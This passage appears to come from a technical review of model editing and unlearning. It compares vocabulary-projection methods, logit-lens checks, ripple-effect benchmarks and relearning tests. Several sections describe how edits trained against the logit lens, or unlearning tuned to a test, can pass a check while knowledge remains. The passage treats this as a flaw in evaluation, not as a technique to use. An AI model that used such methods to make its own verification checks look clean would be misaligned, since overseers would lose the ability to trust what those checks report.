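PISCES uses vocabulary projection because of an earlier result from the same group. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of describing a feature: by the texts that activate it most, by its projected tokens, and by the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified it. They call the projection correlative and the third method causal. A language model wrote each description, and another had to identify which of three sets of generated text came from amplifying the described feature, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

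For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, descriptions based on projected tokens led to the right choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% for descriptions based on amplification and 49.2% for those based on activating texts. Projection thus predicted a feature's effect on the output somewhat better than activating texts did, and about as well as amplification, the causal method. Combining methods improved accuracy further, but even the best combinations reached only about 45% to 50% for features from MLP layers, the kind that PISCES edits. Projection also did worse in early layers.

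The text that activates a feature can differ in topic from the tokens the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues describe a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who erased this feature to remove the concept of war could damage the model's writing about business. In a manual comparison of 100 features, descriptions based on the activating texts and on the projected tokens were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For the rest, one description was more general than the other or the two covered different aspects of the feature.

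Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this difference with two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that also appear among its top 20 projected tokens. The output score tests whether amplifying the feature promotes those projected tokens. Let $p$ be the probability of the highest-ranked of these tokens, $r$ its rank in the model's output and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in

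$$\Big(1 - \frac{r}{V}\Big)\,p$$

when Arad and colleagues amplify the feature on the neutral opening "In my experience,".

Features in Gemma 2's early layers tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, while late layers showed the reverse. For example, a layer 8 feature with variants of "primary" at the top of its list fired on that word, but amplifying it did not make the model write "primary". At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". Amplifying a layer 22 feature with "hair" at the top did make the model write about hair. The two lists look equally clear, so an editor couldn't tell from them alone which feature detects a word and which produces it.

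A low output-score threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of the features. The remaining features were better for steering, while removing the same number at random brought no significant improvement. Arad and colleagues report that filtering improved steering two- to threefold on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, but they were comparing their results with previously published scores. The best threshold raised the score from 0.293 in their own unfiltered runs to 0.546 at one layer, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. They tested only residual-stream features in Gemma 2, so their results don't show how many of PISCES's features would fail.

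Later work on steering also measures features' effects directly. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first ranks features by how much more often they fire on task prompts than on neutral ones, then discards those that barely change the output distribution when amplified. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the features with the highest activation statistics is not optimal. Features picked by activation data instead of token lists therefore still need to be tested for their effect on the output.

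However, a high output score identifies features that make a model write certain words, and suppressing those features may stop the words from appearing without removing the concept. A feature that detects "golf" in an early layer could help later layers retrieve facts about golf. Its output score would be low, but removing it might do more to prevent retrieval. An editor could check by suppressing the feature in a running model and asking multiple-choice questions, which test recognition as well as output.

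Projected tokens also yield far fewer candidate features than activating tokens do. For their own MLP edits, Suslik and colleagues had a language model label features separately from their activating tokens and from their projected tokens. On Gemma, activating tokens yielded an average of 28 relevant features per concept, and projected tokens yielded 7. On Llama, the averages were 90 and 11. For World War II on Gemma, activating tokens yielded 15 features and projected tokens yielded none. The edits used both sets of features together, so the results don't show which set was more useful.

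### ProFS: a subspace chosen from examples

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, removed toxic language with a method that looks similar but relies much less on token lists. ProFS starts from pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. At each layer it edits, it subtracts the model's internal vector for the non-toxic text from the vector for the toxic one. It then removes the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic vector, and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions $s_1, \dots, s_k$ that remain. Finally, it removes these directions from every output vector in the layer:

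$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (s_j^\top v_i)\, s_j$$

After this edit, the neurons write nothing along those directions, whatever the sign of their coefficients. ProFS removes a component without adding an opposing one, so it avoids the sign problem that PISCES has to handle by estimation. Attention heads and unedited layers can still write along the same directions.

With 500 pairs, ProFS reduced the toxicity score of GPT-2 medium's continuations from 48.0% to 26.8%, while perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common fine-tuning method, lowered the score to 36.4% with 2,000 pairs. ProFS worked almost as well when Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in half of the pairs. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its difference vector, which leaves the singular vectors of the set of differences unchanged.

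The paired texts and the decomposition determined the toxic directions, and a statistical estimate followed by cross-validation set their number at two for GPT-2 and ten for the larger models. Uppaal and colleagues used vocabulary projection only to interpret the resulting subspace, which would have been the same without it. In GPT-2, the top tokens for the first two directions were obscenities and insults, while those for the next two were words about topics such as politics, which is consistent with the cutoff of two.

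The lists did influence one design decision. Uppaal and colleagues protected the direction of the average non-toxic vector from the edit because it projected onto commas and words such as "and" and "the". Without this protection, perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model produced nonsense, so their reading of the direction was correct. An editor might have protected it even without the lists, since an average over ordinary texts mostly contains what those texts have in common.

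## Testing whether an edit generalizes and whether a lens can verify it

Giving the right answer to one prompt is the easiest test for an edited model. The model should also use the changed fact when someone rephrases the question, when it writes freely, and when another question depends on that fact. Its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same. If the edit was meant to delete something, a little further training should not bring it back. Some researchers also project the edited model's internal vectors onto the vocabulary to look for traces of the old answer. The value of this last check depends on whether the editor used the same projection to make the edit.

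### Letting the model write the answer

Many evaluations of edits use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the desired answer given the correct earlier tokens. Suppose an edit should produce "New York City", but the model's first choice is "Los". The evaluator marks that token wrong and supplies "New", which makes "York" and "City" easy to predict. The edit scores two tokens out of three, although the model would have written "Los Angeles" on its own.

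*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with free generation. Every editing method did worse when the model had to continue from its own tokens, and the weaker methods lost the most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore treats free generation as a core measure, and notes that the drop is often large after aggressive changes to the weights. Exact matching is a flawed way to score free generation because it rejects correct synonyms. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) adds that testing only the model's output text cannot confirm that the new knowledge replaced the old inside the model.

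How well an edit appears to generalize also depends on the threshold for success. In the original test, the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. *Backward Lens* required it to rank first, and ROME's success rate on paraphrases in GPT-2 XL was about 25 points lower.

### Facts that follow from an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether a changed fact carries over to related ones. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also name Prince as that man's sibling, state the professions of Prince's siblings, and list the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). The edit should also work under the name Prince Roger Nelson, and the model should still name the same sister and mother for him.

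Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand. Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across models and editing methods. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent. MEND is a method that trains a second network to turn gradients into edits:

| Type of question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
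|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new answer | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Questions that reach the subject indirectly | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject, which should not change | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row shows the most worrying result for specificity. ROME did well on the usual test, which uses questions about *similar* subjects. But after an edit, the model failed most of the questions about the edited subject itself that it had previously answered correctly.

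Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by 29 points on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The model could therefore draw many of these inferences when the fact was in its prompt, so weak reasoning does not fully explain the failures after editing. In a sample of ROME's failures on Llama, the model gave the original answer in only 20.5% of cases, so old knowledge was not the main problem either. In the rest, it said that the answer was unknown or wrote something wrong or irrelevant.

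These models are now several generations old, and ROME's scores rose with model size. More recent work also measures the opposite problem, edits that spread too far. *RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, describes a tool that builds question sets from Wikipedia to measure this spread. For example, removing knowledge of virology may also damage what a model knows about allergies.

### Edited models that return to the old answer

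*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one in certain contexts. In the paper's example, an edited Llama 3 8B completed "The President of the United States is" with the new answer, but gave the old one when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

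They tried three kinds of context: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that mentions it. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer on cases from CounterFact, in percent. On the plain prompts, every method succeeded at least 94% of the time:

| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
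| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These rates do not show how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues kept a case only if a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned to the old answer on it. They did not use PMET or AlphaEdit to select cases, so the high rates for those two methods show that contexts that bring back the old answer under one method often do so under others.

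Because the old answer also appears in the context, the model may be either recalling the old fact or copying the name. Repeating "Joe Biden" could raise the probability of "Joe Biden" even in a model that had never learned who was president. Repeating the name of someone who never held the office would help distinguish copying from recall.

### How far the diagnosis depends on the logit lens

Xie and colleagues used activation patching to trace the reversion to two places. They ran the edited model on the plain prompt and replaced one vector at a time with its counterpart from the run with the added context. Replacing early-layer vectors at the last token of the subject's name made the new answer less likely. Replacing late-layer vectors at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one. Neither finding depends on a vocabulary projection, since activation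 patching doesn't require one.

Their account of the early layers does depend on the logit lens. With the context present, the lens gave the new answer less probability, most clearly in about layers 5 to 15, and ranked the old answer even lower. They conclude that the context blocks the new fact without building up the old one. But the lens often fails to decode layers this early, so a low rank for the old answer is weak evidence that the information is missing.

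For the late layers, they used the lens to select attention heads whose projected output gave the old answer a probability above 10%, then ablated those heads by setting them to zero. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads therefore contribute to the reversion, but the old answer remained more probable. The specificity of the effect is hard to judge without a comparison with the same number of random heads. The result also does not show that these heads store the old fact, because ablating heads that copy names from the context would have the same effect.

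Xie and colleagues also decomposed the heads' output matrices into singular vectors. For each head, they picked the 5% of vectors whose removal most reduced the old answer's probability under the lens, then decoded those vectors' output with the same lens. In several heads, the old answer was among the top five tokens more than half the time, and the new answer rarely was. This result was almost inevitable, because they had chosen the vectors for their effect on the old answer under that lens. Removing the vectors from the running model was a better test, and it lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 52.8%.

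### Deleted facts in intermediate layers

Researchers can also use a lens to check whether an edit left information behind. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and MEMIT to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover each answer within 20 guesses. In one test, the guesses were tokens that ranked high under the logit lens in intermediate layers. In another, they were tokens whose probability changed sharply from one layer to the next. In a third, which used no internal information, they were sampled from the model's answers to rephrased questions.

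They compared several objectives for the edit. Two of these trained the edit against the lens itself, either by keeping the answer out of the top tokens at each chosen layer or by making the lens's distribution as flat as possible. The table gives the percentage of facts recovered after deletion with ROME:

| Objective of the edit | High rank in a layer | Change between layers | Rephrased questions |
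|---|---|---|---|
| Output a meaningless word | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Lower the answer's probability | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| Keep the answer out of the lens's top tokens | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| Flatten the lens's distribution | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |

In the first row, the edits had almost entirely suppressed the answers on the original prompts, yet the lens found more than a third of them in earlier layers. Some of these might be chance matches, since a question about a country could put "Spain" among 20 candidates even in a model that never knew the answer. The recovery rate would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for such a model.

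In the third row, the editor trained against the high-rank test. Recovery by that test fell to 4.4%, but the closely related test of changes between layers still recovered 20.3%. Flattening the distribution defeated both lens tests, but rephrased questions still recovered about 28%. Someone relying on the lens would have concluded that these edits had removed nearly everything.

Behavioral tests can lose their value in the same way. Patil and colleagues tried adding rephrased questions to the editing objective. This worked when the test reused those questions, but the model still revealed 29.3% of the answers when given new rephrasings. More aggressive edits helped, but they lowered accuracy on neighboring facts by 27.8 points.

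### Concept vectors that survive unlearning

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for leftover knowledge in the weights instead of the activations. They searched Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B for "concept vectors", which are neurons' output vectors whose top tokens clearly describe one concept. GPT-4 rated the token lists, and the researchers chose the clearest by hand. They kept a vector only if adding random noise to it substantially changed the model's answers about its concept while answers about other concepts stayed similar.

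This check rejected 19.2% of the vectors in Llama and 26.5% in OLMo, so even some of the clearest lists in each model did not identify a neuron with the expected effect. These rates estimate the risk of editing from a list alone, but only for hand-picked vectors from the middle and upper layers.

For the 285 vectors that passed, Hong and colleagues measured how unlearning changed the top 200 tokens. The overlap in the table is the number of tokens found in both lists divided by the number found in either. The other columns compare the model's answers with its own earlier answers, on a scale where 1 means identical. All the figures are for Llama:

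| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Questions about the concept | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference (fine-tuning) | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO (fine-tuning) | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| MEMIT, meaningless answer | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| MEMIT, flattened lens distribution | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damage to the concept vector itself | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Fine-tuning changed the model's answers drastically but left the token lists almost intact. Hong and colleagues conclude that it suppresses knowledge without erasing it. Their measurements of activation coefficients partly support this. Over ten concepts, the average coefficient of the concept vector fell from 2.50 to 1.42 after DPO, so the model used the same vector less. Some adversarial prompts raised it to as much as 2.16. But the same prompts also raised it in the original model, from 2.50 to as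 much as 3.58, so their effect was not specific to reversing the unlearning.

The last row of the table needs more caution because its near-zero overlap was guaranteed. The researchers added noise to the concept vector, trained only that vector to make text about the concept less likely, and then read tokens from the same vector. The model's answers about the concept changed less than after fine-tuning, so other weights must also hold relevant information, and much of it can remain after the tokens disappear from one vector.

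Damaging the vector made the model harder to attack. At settings that kept the score on unrelated questions between 0.7 and 0.8, adversarial prompts raised Llama's score on the deleted concepts to no more than 0.05. This is good evidence that the chosen vectors matter, although Hong and colleagues restricted their benchmark to concepts for which such vectors exist.

### When the edit and the test use the same projection

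Measuring a token's projection after an edit that lowers it mostly confirms that the edit was computed correctly. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the target token's unembedding vector is $(1, 0)$. A layer represents a private fact as $(3, 3)$, and the edit changes this to $(0, 3)$. The token's logit lens score is now zero, but the second coordinate still identifies the fact. A later layer that copies that coordinate into the first would restore the token's score.

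REVS offers a way to see how much this matters in practice, since it pushes a token down neurons' token lists and its evaluation includes a logit-lens test. Ashuach and colleagues calculate their efficacy measure from the lens at every layer and take the lowest result. The final layer is among those layers, so the lens score should fall below the output score only if an earlier layer reveals more than the output does. Higher scores mean better concealment:

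| Model and data | Method | Final output | Logit lens, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, social security numbers | REVS | 98.88 | 98.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, email addresses | REVS | 59.65 | 59.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, web addresses | REVS | 78.22 | 78.22 |
| GPT-J, social security numbers | REVS | 99.95 | 99.12 |
| GPT-J, email addresses | REVS | 97.22 | 81.05 |
| GPT-J, email addresses | MEMIT | 88.23 | 79.62 |
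| GPT-J, email addresses | Trained against the lens | 82.55 | 82.55 |

On Llama 3 8B, the lens test added nothing to the output test for edits made with either REVS or MEMIT. The matching scores for REVS aren't a sign that it had an unfair advantage, because the two scores were also identical for MEMIT on all three datasets.

The email addresses in GPT-J are more informative. REVS scored 97.22% at the output but only 81.05% under the lens, so some intermediate layers still ranked the target tokens highly. An edit based on vocabulary projection can therefore fail a test that uses the same projection. This is probably because REVS demotes the token in the output of MLP blocks, while the test applies the lens to the whole residual stream, which also contains the output of attention heads and unedited neurons. The method in the last row, from Patil and colleagues, trains against lens readings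 of the residual stream and showed no gap. The circularity argument predicts this result, but one comparison cannot establish the cause.

The ablation results on GPT-J are consistent with the main results. With the rarest tokens as targets, efficacy was 96.1%, while a combined score for the lens test and two other extraction tests was 83.9%. Using token lists to choose among active neurons raised the combined score only from 81.8% to 84.2%.

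One of those other tests looks for large changes in a token's score between layers. On Llama 3 8B, the unedited model already scored 96.80% on social security numbers and 91.15% on email addresses, meaning the test could seldom find information that the model was reproducing in its output. REVS's scores of 98.92% and 91.85% are therefore almost no evidence of deletion. An extraction test should succeed on the original model before anyone draws conclusions from its failure on the edited one.

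### Checks that do not share the projection

A different readout can help check an edit, but the result depends on which model it is fitted on. A tuned lens trained on the edited model learns to match that model's output, including the absence of the deleted answer. Fitting the lens on the original model and applying it to the edited one avoids this if the edit has not changed the hidden-state coordinates too much. The tuned lens still uses the same unembedding matrix as the first readout, so it is only partly independent of it.

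A trained probe doesn't need the unembedding matrix, so in the two-coordinate example it could find the fact in the second coordinate. Ashuach and colleagues call for tests with probes, like those that Guo and colleagues ran on their edited models. The editor should train the probe on other facts of the same kind, since a probe trained on the deleted fact might learn the answer from its own training labels. If the probe recovers the deleted fact, the information is still present, but the model may no longer use it.

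*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a test that measures use. It takes activations from a model that never learned the information, inserts them into the original model one layer at a time, and records how much the prediction of the answer worsens. It then repeats this with activations from the unlearned model. For layer $l$, the share of knowledge erased is

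$$\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{never learned}}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

If inserting activations from the model that never learned the fact lowers the prediction score by 4, and inserting those from the unlearned model lowers it by 1, unlearning has removed only a quarter of what it should have from that layer. The method leaves out layers where the first drop is negligible and combines the rest into one score. It needs no token lists, but it needs a comparison model trained without the information, which is usually too expensive for a large model.

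Behavioral tests need prompts that were not used in the edit, preferably of different types. New open-ended questions would not have revealed the knowledge that a model could still use on multiple-choice questions after a PISCES edit. Similarly, standard benchmarks did not detect the damage that Output Vector Editing did to other uses of a token.

Relearning tests, which exposed knowledge that PISCES left behind, don't depend on the projection either. But fast relearning is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a capable model may also learn a new subject quickly. The forum post *Machine unlearning evaluations as interpretability* describes comparing the unlearned model's relearning time with the time a model retrained without the material takes to learn it. The ratio of the two times should be close to 1. If the unlearned model takes longer, the unlearning procedure has probably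 optimized for the test, and slow relearning no longer shows that the model resembles one never trained on the material.
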